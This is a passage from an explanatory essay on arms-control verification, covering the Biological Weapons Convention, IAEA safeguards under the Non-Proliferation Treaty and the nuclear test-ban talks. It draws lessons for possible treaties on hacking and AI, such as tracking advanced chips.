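Meselson then took a team to the city to investigate the outbreak. They asked survivors and victims' families where each person had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the laboratory, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team published its findings in the journal *Science* in 1994.

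This was an unusually good case for investigators because the accident had left bodies, dead animals and a wind record, but they still learned little from it about the size of the Soviet programme. Western governments learned that mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989, and then from Alibek.

### Inspections in Russia and Iraq

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let each other's experts visit biological sites, first civilian and later military. British and American teams went to several former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, and some of what they saw was hard to explain as civilian work. Russian experts in turn were suspicious of a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built for biological weapons in the Second World War.

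The three governments could not agree on rules for military sites, and the visits stopped. Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories.

UN inspectors had more success in Iraq, which had to accept them after losing the Gulf War of 1991. They found that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could have needed. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The quantities had revealed the programme, as the wording of Article I implies they can. But Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, and no major power would accept inspections on those terms.

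### The protocol of 2001

The discoveries in Russia and Iraq led the Convention's members to negotiate a legally binding protocol on verification from 1995 to 2001. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), the body that conducted the talks, would have required each member to send an initial declaration to a new international organisation within 60 days of the protocol taking effect. The draft used square brackets to mark wording that delegates had not agreed on, including the mention of the organisation, the 60-day deadline and the word "verification".

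By spring 2001 the chair had produced a complete text of about 200 pages. Members would have had to declare their biological defence programmes, their most secure laboratories, their vaccine factories and some other facilities. The new organisation would have visited declared sites chosen at random and asked for further visits when a declaration was unclear. A member could also have requested a short-notice investigation of a suspected weapons site or an unusual outbreak of disease.

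The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would endanger defence secrets and confidential business information. A government that wanted to cheat could work at an undeclared site or clean its equipment before a visit. Drug companies feared that inspectors would learn valuable production methods. American officials also worried that other members would use the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment.

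Supporters replied that no inspection system catches every cheat. They argued that regular declarations and visits would have made a programme the size of Biopreparat harder to hide, and that the chance of an investigation would have made cheating riskier. A similar system already existed for chemical weapons, under a treaty that took effect in 1997. The treaty lets members demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site, though Brown and Friedman note that no member had ever done so.

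Some governments suspected the United States of protecting secret work. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without germs, to study how well it worked. The US government called this defensive research, which the Convention allows, but it would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Moscow. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the negotiations never resumed.

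The protocol probably would not have caught a careful cheat. But its failure left the Convention with voluntary annual reports, in which members list such things as their high-security laboratories. Brown and Friedman found that too few members submit these reports, largely for fear of revealing valuable information.

### The working group in December 2026

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven subjects in the group's mandate, including verification. The mandate allows the group to propose legally binding measures, but every decision requires consensus. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, reaching only page 21 of a 29-page draft, according to CBW Events (2025), a British service that monitors the talks.

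According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed on 93.5% of their report's text, formally or in informal meetings, by the end of the next-to-last session in August 2026. That figure overstates their progress, because the remaining passages were among the hardest and no state is bound by the agreed ones until all states accept the whole report. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members also remained divided over exports. Some want easier access to biological technology for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales.

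On the last day a Dutch diplomat found a compromise on what future talks about verification should cover. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, it lists three topics that follow Article I: prohibited activities, germs and toxins including their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. So on verification, members can expect four years of work to produce at most a new group to discuss it. They are closer to creating two other bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help poorer members with biology and public health.

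The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to agree that week so that the report could go to the Convention's review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

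### Could AI check compliance?

In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the protocol. Russia called the idea "brilliant". But Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, found no further action by that December. The disarmament blog The Trench published a critical post titled *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025). The detailed CBW Events reports on the August 2026 session mention no American proposal for such a system.

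Experts disagree about how useful AI would be for verification, but Fluegel writes that none of them expects it to solve the problem alone. AI could search scientific papers and other public information for signs of a hidden programme, and help poorer countries prepare their annual reports. An AI system with access to Iraq's import records might have noticed the country's strange purchases sooner.

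It would still need information that governments keep secret, and somebody would have to visit any suspicious site. Rivals would also have to trust the system. China or Russia could reasonably suspect that an American model would overlook American laboratories, and neither would want to give an American company detailed data about its own laboratories. Fluegel suggests treating Trump's speech mainly as a chance to get American support for the Convention, which seems more realistic than treating it as a plan for verification.

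### Why states have not used germs

No state is known to have used biological weapons in war since 1945. CBW Events gives the Convention much of the credit for keeping such weapons from becoming widespread. Brown and Friedman offer some support for this, finding that between 1945 and 2000 the number of states with biological weapons fell most sharply right after the Convention opened for signature. But they stress that nobody knows how many states would have given up the weapons anyway. The United States and others had done so before there was a treaty.

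The treaty also cannot explain why the states that broke it refrained from using biological weapons. The Soviet Union produced germs for war, and Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but neither is known to have used these weapons against an enemy.

Another explanation is a taboo, a feeling that using disease as a weapon is too shameful to consider. Governments behave as if they feared the shame. Soviet officials invented a story about bad meat, and no state today openly claims to have biological weapons. But a state that hides a weapon may still use it, and the taboo did not stop Japan from using disease as a weapon against China. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald have argued that a similar taboo helped to prevent gas attacks in the Second World War. Brown and Friedman give more weight to Allied threats to retaliate in kind.

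Lewis thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. In Lewis's view, AI makes it easier to design more sophisticated weapons but doesn't remove these difficulties. NTI similarly notes that biological weapons could be cheap and devastating but are slow and unpredictable compared with other weapons. Lewis exaggerates in writing that practically nobody has used them. Japan used them in China, and anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001. It is also hard to see why the Soviet Union spent so much on these weapons for so long if they are so useless.

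A weapon's usefulness to a state depends on what other weapons the state has and whom it might fight. Nixon found biological weapons unattractive because he had better ways to destroy an enemy. Soviet planners apparently saw a use for them in an all-out war, which never came. Iraq had a reason to use them in 1991, but the United States had warned that it would respond to their use with overwhelming force.

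The limited usefulness of biological weapons best explains why the major powers accepted a ban without inspections. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the treaty to restrain the states that cheated. The treaty probably helped most by discouraging other states from starting programmes and by giving those that wanted to quit a respectable way to do so. The treaty and the taboo against biological weapons have strengthened each other for fifty years, so their effects are hard to separate.

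### What carries over to hacking

The encouraging lesson Brown and Friedman draw from this history is that states will sometimes sign and even obey a treaty they cannot verify. They also explain why this lesson probably won't help with hacking. Governments gave up biological weapons partly because they expected little from them, but they find hacking extremely useful and are still getting better at it. An American president who renounced hacking would give up something the intelligence agencies use every day.

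Being cheated could also do more harm under a cyber agreement than it did under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet programme is the best historical support for James Van de Velde's fear that the United States would keep a promise about infrastructure while Russia secretly broke it. The Soviet Union violated the convention for nearly two decades while the United States complied. But the United States had given up little that it wanted, and it could still deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A government that stopped preparing cyber operations while its rival continued could be at a real disadvantage in the next crisis, and it could not credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for a blackout.

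Compliance would be harder to verify in cyberspace than it is for biological weapons. Brown and Friedman point out that a military hacking centre would look like an ordinary software company to visiting inspectors, who could not tell an offensive unit from a defensive one. There would also be no bulk purchases like those that exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme.

Copying Article I's general-purpose criterion into a cyber treaty would not solve the problem of dual use. Article I works as a rule, even though nobody can enforce it, because all states agree that medicine and protection against disease are legitimate purposes. States have no such agreement about hacking, because governments want to keep spying on each other. A treaty that banned access to foreign power grids "for hostile purposes" would let any intruder claim to be only spying, and no major power would accept a ban on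 all unauthorised access.

Hacking also horrifies people much less than disease does, so a treaty against it could rely less on that horror for support. Brown and Friedman observe that cyber weapons generally produce no gruesome pictures, and they see little reason for governments to consider them worse than bombs. That is true of most hacking, but a long blackout that killed hospital patients would be an exception.

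The comparison with biological weapons fits malware that spreads by itself and destroys whatever it reaches much better than it fits spying, which is reliable and which states do constantly. Self-spreading malware can hit the attacker's own side, as Russia found when NotPetya damaged Russian companies. Brown and Friedman expect such accidents to matter less for code than for germs, because an attacker can tell its own side which flaws to fix. That works only if its companies install the fixes before the malware reaches them. States may therefore be more willing to give up self-spreading destructive code than hacking in general, for much the same reason that Nixon gave up biological weapons.

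## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear ones. Neither superpower would give up its nuclear weapons, so in 1968 they agreed on a treaty to stop other countries from getting them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) openly treats its members unequally. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has inspectors. Their methods work because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce and can be weighed.

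### The bargain of 1968

UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire such weapons and to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities.

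In return, the treaty recognises every member's "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy and commits those with the technology to share it. The five must also "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and no inspector checks whether they comply. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

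The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. France and China joined only in 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. India had fought a war with China in 1962 and did not want to give up a weapon that China was allowed to keep. Brazil considered the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

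### Why two rivals wrote it together

The superpowers' main shared worry was that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* quotes President Kennedy telling the Soviet foreign minister that "our particular concern regarding dissemination was Germany". The United States had proposed a nuclear-armed NATO fleet with crews from several countries, partly to give the Germans less reason to demand their own weapons. The Soviet Union, however, saw the fleet as a way for the Germans to get nuclear weapons.

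CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the American and Soviet governments settled whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons between 1964 and 1966. NATO kept its existing arrangements, under which American nuclear weapons sat on allied territory under American control, and West Germany got none of its own. Alberque (2017) shows that American and Soviet diplomats then worked closely together to draft the treaty's first two articles so that these arrangements would remain legal. In the Arms Control Association interview *Lawrence Weiler*, Weiler, one of the American negotiators, says that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its own long-range weapons until it had an answer about Germany. The two governments announced talks on those limits on the day they signed the treaty.

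Historians disagree about how much other factors mattered. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that both superpowers had seen allies, France and China, become harder to control once they had nuclear weapons. Leopoldo Nuti, in a discussion published by ISSF, gives more weight to the German question and to the Soviet Union's growing nuclear strength, which left each superpower able to destroy the other. On either account, each superpower wanted the treaty for its own security and did not have to trust the other's good intentions.

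### How inspectors keep the accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that treaty members without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for permitted purposes. Its system of checks, called safeguards, resembles a financial audit.

A state first declares its nuclear material and sends the agency the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the plant with the design and choose points at which to measure everything that enters or leaves. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send small samples to a laboratory. They then put seals on material that should stay put and install cameras, so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit. Periodically the operator takes stock, and the inspectors check the result against this equation:

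missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg.

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should have 70 kg left. If somebody has secretly removed 8 kg, inspectors will find only 62 kg, and the equation gives (60 + 200 − 190) − 62 = 8. Measurements at such a plant are typically off by about 0.5%, or 1 kg on the 200 kg received, so an 8 kg gap is far too large to dismiss as measurement error.

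The operator could try to hide the gap by filling containers with something else, but a radiation reading or a sample could expose the substitution. The operator could also record that 198 kg left the plant when only 190 kg did. The agency matches shipments with receipts, so the receiving plant would have to falsify its records too.

The method works less well at very large plants. At a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the expected error is about 1%. If such a plant handled 8,000 kg a year, the error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and inspectors could not detect the loss of 8 kg from the accounts alone. They have to rely more on cameras, seals and frequent visits. Time is also short, because a state that had prepared everything else could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) objects that inspections are hardly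 a surprise, since the agency normally gives 24 hours' to a week's notice.

The safeguards system is nevertheless extensive. Figures the American Nuclear Society posted for a 2021 meeting list about 24,800 seals, 1,563 cameras and more than 212,000 significant quantities of material under safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states have only voluntary agreements, which let them withdraw material from inspection, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains.

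### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the treaty early, and for years inspectors visited its main nuclear centre and found all the declared material accounted for. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors could search anywhere in the country. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with electromagnetic separators like those the United States had used in the 1940s. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying this equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

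The accounts had balanced because Iraq had kept the programme out of them. Inspectors checked whether a state's declaration was correct, but had no good way to tell whether it was complete. In 1993 the agency began work to fix this, and in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to accept.

A state that accepts the Additional Protocol has to report much more, including its uranium mines, its nuclear research and any factories that make enrichment equipment. According to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, inspectors can also visit places that an ordinary safeguards agreement doesn't cover, usually at a day's notice. They can wipe surfaces and test the dust, because enrichment leaves tiny particles that are very hard to clean away. But states can refuse the protocol, including those with the most to hide. According to the American Nuclear Society,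 134 states had it in force, compared with 183 that had a safeguards agreement.

### Controls on suppliers

The treaty also bars members from selling nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. In 1971 a group of exporters led by the Swiss official Claude Zangger began to work out which equipment this rule covered. The group produced a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggers a demand for safeguards.

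India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its own guidelines in 1978. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group extended its controls to dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools that can make parts for cars or for the spinning centrifuges that enrich uranium.

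Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, got around these controls. He took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The designs were easy to copy because they were information, but Khan's customers still had to build thousands of centrifuges, find uranium and run the machines for years, which gave inspectors and spies many chances to notice. Libya bought a great deal from the network and gave up its programme in 2003 without having built a working enrichment plant.

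### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea is the clearest case of inspectors detecting cheating and being unable to stop it. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA's laboratory analysis indicated that it had done so several times, and so probably had more plutonium than it admitted. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

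North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice ran out, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production. After that deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. According to the National Security Archive, American officials had warned before the treaty was signed that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then withdraw and quickly build weapons.

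The IAEA cannot punish violations. It can only report them to the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

### Iran, a member under attack

In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. Inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran then gradually stopped observing the limits.

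By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the level its power reactor needs. With further enrichment, that would be enough for roughly ten bombs. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites later that month. Iran then restricted the inspectors' access, and the IAEA could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. The wider war of 2026 began eight months later.

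Inspections provided much of what the outside world knew about Iran's programme. Inspectors' counts of the centrifuges at Natanz even helped analysts estimate the damage from Stuxnet. But other governments may conclude that leaving the treaty and building weapons is safer than staying in it, because two nuclear-armed states bombed Iran while it was a member, and nobody has attacked North Korea since it left and built weapons.

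### The treaty in 2026

Members review the treaty about every five years, and their May 2026 conference in New York was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the last-minute talks failed over a paragraph saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) notes that the United States had insisted on mentioning Iran's programme. When the conference's president tried to save at least a procedural decision, Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*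 (2026).

Negotiators had already weakened the draft to try to reach agreement. They removed a call for a new treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, and a passage on interference with the systems that command them. Hacking is one way to interfere with those systems, so the conference dropped a subject that the NPT and the cyber talks share. The treaty remains in force, and its members' legal obligations have not changed.

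The promise to disarm looks weaker than it did a few years ago. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each side inspect the other. Russia stopped the inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both governments said they would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. According to AP's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026), this left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century.

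On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders, in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) commits them to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" but sets no limits or timetable. China has little reason to accept a cap, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

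China has traditionally refused such talks until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observes that Xi did not repeat that condition, which is a hopeful sign. In the 1960s, the superpowers cooperated best on preventing proliferation because they already had nuclear weapons, and the same reason applies to all three countries today.

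### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

In March 1963 Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine: the original five, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time and had reason to stress the danger. Forecasts of that period also relied heavily on which countries could build a bomb, and some of those countries may never have wanted one. The gap between the 20 nuclear states forecast and the nine that exist is therefore an unreliable measure of what any policy achieved. Still, the temptation was real, since more than 30 states have at some point explored building nuclear weapons.

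Scholars don't agree on how much credit the treaty deserves for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Knox and Squassoni (2021) write that most observers consider it pivotal. Coe and Vaynman find that it substantially reduced proliferation, though they say earlier studies had found otherwise. They argue that most states complied because the bargain suited them, which left few enough holdouts for the superpowers to coerce.

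Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that states with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to seek their own weapons. The political scientist Jacques Hymans emphasised the technical and managerial difficulty of building them. All seven weapons projects begun before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the ten begun since then did, and those took about 17 years. Hymans blames governments that interfered with their own scientists.

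These explanations are hard to separate, partly because 1970 is also the year the treaty took effect. Safeguards and export controls made later projects slower and forced states to hide them. In the 1970s the United States used threats to its alliance with South Korea to press it to abandon a weapons programme. The treaty gave South Korea a recognised commitment to make, and it ratified the treaty in 1975. The treaty probably deserves substantial credit, but mainly in combination with American and Soviet power and the difficulty of making fissile material.

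### A copy leaves no gap in the accounts

Safeguards work because material diverted to a bomb is missing from somewhere else. Exploits and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are information, so they can be copied without removing the original. If a spy copied a company's model weights, the opening and closing stocks in the inspectors' equation would both be one model, and inspectors would find nothing missing.

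A company might notice a break-in, but an audit of what it still has would not reveal that anything had been copied. Audits are even less useful for exploits, because a rival can find the same flaw independently. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no agreement can recover the copies.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. Few companies can make them, and developing a frontier model takes thousands of them in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Proposals to monitor AI therefore often start with chips.

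| | Plutonium | Exploits and model weights | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | A few large, specialised plants | Anyone with a copy can make another | A few companies with complex factories |
| Sign of a theft | Missing weight | Perhaps traces of an intrusion | Missing hardware |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg | One copy | Depends on the task, and falls as methods improve |
| Peaceful use | Fuel and research | Testing and repairing software, and for models almost any office work | Almost any kind of computing |

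Tracking chips is much more useful for identifying who can develop a new frontier model than for identifying who is using an existing one to hack. An attack with an existing open-weight model needs so little computing power that no inspector could find it. An inspector who counts chips also learns little about their purpose. Highly enriched uranium is suspicious in itself in a country with no civilian need for it, but any large technology company would have a data centre full of chips.

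The copied centrifuge designs that Khan's network spread were dangerous, but using them required uranium and machinery, which gave other governments years to respond. Using a copied exploit may require only a vulnerable target and an internet connection.

### Haves and have-nots again

Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing the benefits of the technology, as the NPT does. Sharing nuclear power is easier because ordinary reactor fuel can't be used directly in a bomb, whereas the same AI model can repair software or attack it. As a compromise, a developer could let other countries use a model on the developer's own computers, where it can watch for misuse. Russia does something similar with Iran's power reactor, supplying the fuel and taking it back after use. But the supplier can cut the customer off, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found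 in June 2026.

Countries without leading AI companies would have good reason to distrust such a bargain, because the five nuclear powers have kept their weapons for more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament. The NPT's members nevertheless extended it indefinitely in 1995. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that, although many states considered the arrangement unjust, the United States could push the extension through because no rival was left to protect the holdouts. Today the United States and China each have a rival that could do so.

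It is also too late to confine the ability to attack to a few states, as the NPT tried to do with nuclear weapons. Only five states had tested nuclear weapons by the NPT's cut-off date, whereas dozens already have some ability to hack other states. A treaty could at most try to keep the strongest AI models from spreading further. Its equivalent of the NPT's first article would oblige governments to stop companies from publishing such models. The NPT needed no such rule for companies, because governments controlled the weapons. Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI companies can now alter global security faster than states can design rules.

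China would have to change the most at first, because its companies publish the best open-weight models. The Soviet Union and the United States each wanted to keep a particular country from getting the bomb. The United States and China may both come to fear criminals or smaller states armed with a freely available model, but so far neither has treated that as a reason to stop its own companies from publishing one.

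## The nuclear test bans

Nuclear testing was easier to limit than possession because instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, while inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have to enter a plant to find out what is in it. From 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted testing in stages, roughly in the order in which they could check each other's compliance. A full ban also promised to slow the arms race, because a government can't fully rely on a complicated new warhead that it has never exploded.

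| Step | What it stopped | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1958–1961 | All tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | Its own instruments |
| Treaty of 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Its own instruments |
| Treaty of 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Its own instruments, and from 1990 measurements at the other side's test site |
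| Treaty of 1996, not in force | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide network, plus inspections once the treaty is in force |

### The Geneva experts of 1958

Public fear of fallout started the test-ban talks. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the Soviet Union and the United States then disagreed about whether to ban tests or set up controls first. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first because it feared that inspectors would spy. The United States wanted controls first because it thought a closed society could test in secret.

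Experts from both sides met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out what instruments could detect. They agreed fairly easily about tests in the air and under water. Underground tests were much harder to agree on because there had been only one fully contained underground explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT).

The Soviet experts proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, and two American physicists calculated that a worldwide network would need about 650. The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which they expected to identify 90% of underground events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. The rest would require on-site inspections, but the experts did not agree on who would decide when to inspect. The Western side wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet side wanted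 a veto over inspections.

President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year once negotiations began on 31 October. All three nuclear powers rushed through a series of tests in the remaining weeks, and then stopped.

### The moratorium and its collapse

In January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviet one that data from the last American tests before the pause showed the Geneva network could reliably identify explosions only from about 20 kilotons, not 5. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero.

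A White House panel met that month to find ways to improve the network without adding manned posts, according to the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. It recommended 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and unmanned stations in earthquake zones. The Soviet negotiators refused to consider the new American data because the instruments were not the ones the experts had specified.

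Meanwhile, nobody was checking whether either side was preparing to test again. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it did not do so then. France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government ended its moratorium and began its largest series of tests yet, including a 58-megaton bomb, the most powerful ever exploded.

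The series had obviously taken a long time to prepare. American officials had not even let their weapons laboratories buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to resume testing. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the Soviet Union had made sizeable gains and had done much of the preliminary research during the pause. The moratorium had stopped the explosions, which each side could partly detect, but each side's preparations remained hidden from the other.

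### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

In 1958 the experts relied on a single clue to tell explosions from earthquakes, which was the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every seismic station. In an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so at some stations the ground should first move down. The method turned out to be unreliable because background noise often hides the first movement.

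In the 1960s, seismologists found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing different kinds of waves from the same event. The fastest waves, called P-waves, travel through the Earth's interior by squeezing and stretching the rock. Slower surface waves spread out along the ground. Explosions and earthquakes both make P-waves, but an earthquake's sliding motion makes much stronger surface waves.

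To tell an explosion from an earthquake, an analyst compares the magnitude calculated from the P-waves (mb) with the magnitude calculated from the surface waves (Ms). An American test in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would be expected to have an Ms of about 6.1. In Nevada the typical gap was 0.8. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, this means earthquakes there made surface waves about six times larger than explosions with the same mb.

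Seismologists could identify 90% of events of mb 4.5 or more as earthquakes because they were too deep for anyone to drill to, or too far out at sea. They could sort the other 10% by comparing the waves. But early calculations of depth could be badly wrong. The first analysis of a 1961 American test in New Mexico placed the explosion about 130 km down, which would have made it an earthquake, when the bomb had actually been at about 350 metres.

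### From magnitude to yield

The usual formula for estimating the size of an explosion is

mb = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the rock at the test site and on how well the region carries seismic waves. For the Nevada test site, Richards and Zavales give a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. For the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan they give a = 4.45 and b = 0.75.

In 1960 the United States proposed banning all underground tests above magnitude 4.75. In Nevada that magnitude corresponds to a yield Y of about 10 kilotons, since log₁₀(Y) = (4.75 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 1.02. In Kazakhstan it corresponds to 2.5 kilotons, since log₁₀(Y) = (4.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 0.4. American experts thought the limit would be about 19 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold but refused a quota of inspections and wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. Neither side knew that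 the threshold would have limited Soviet tests to about a quarter of the yield allowed for American ones.

### The big hole

In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter came up with a way to cheat on a test ban. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to crush the rock, and much less of the energy turns into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton bomb look like a 1-kiloton one.

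Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists seemed stunned when he and Latter presented the theory in Geneva, because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. They accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it could work in practice. Small chemical explosions in cavities later supported the idea, though with a smaller effect. In 1966 the United States exploded a nuclear device with a yield of 380 tonnes in a salt cavity that an earlier test had left in Mississippi, and the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than normal.

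Cheating in this way would be difficult. A cavity for a few hundred tonnes has to be tens of metres wide, and the cheat has to dispose of the excavated material secretly. An American project to test the idea with a 100-tonne explosion had spent more than its planned $3.2 million by 1965 without starting on the cavity. But nobody could rule out decoupling for small explosions, and opponents of a ban did not need to show that the Soviet Union had tried it. Edward Teller, who promoted nuclear weapons development, compared a test ban to Prohibition and thought the bootlegger had the advantage over the police.

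### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

By 1962 the main obstacle to a complete ban was disagreement over how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory. The United States had asked for 20 a year, and the Soviet Union had offered three. The Cuban missile crisis that October made both sides keener to agree. President Kennedy lowered his request to between eight and ten, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept two or three. The two sides also considered putting sealed automatic seismometers ("black boxes") inside each other's territory. The Americans thought seven might be enough, but the Soviet side agreed to only three, and the talks ended in January 1963.

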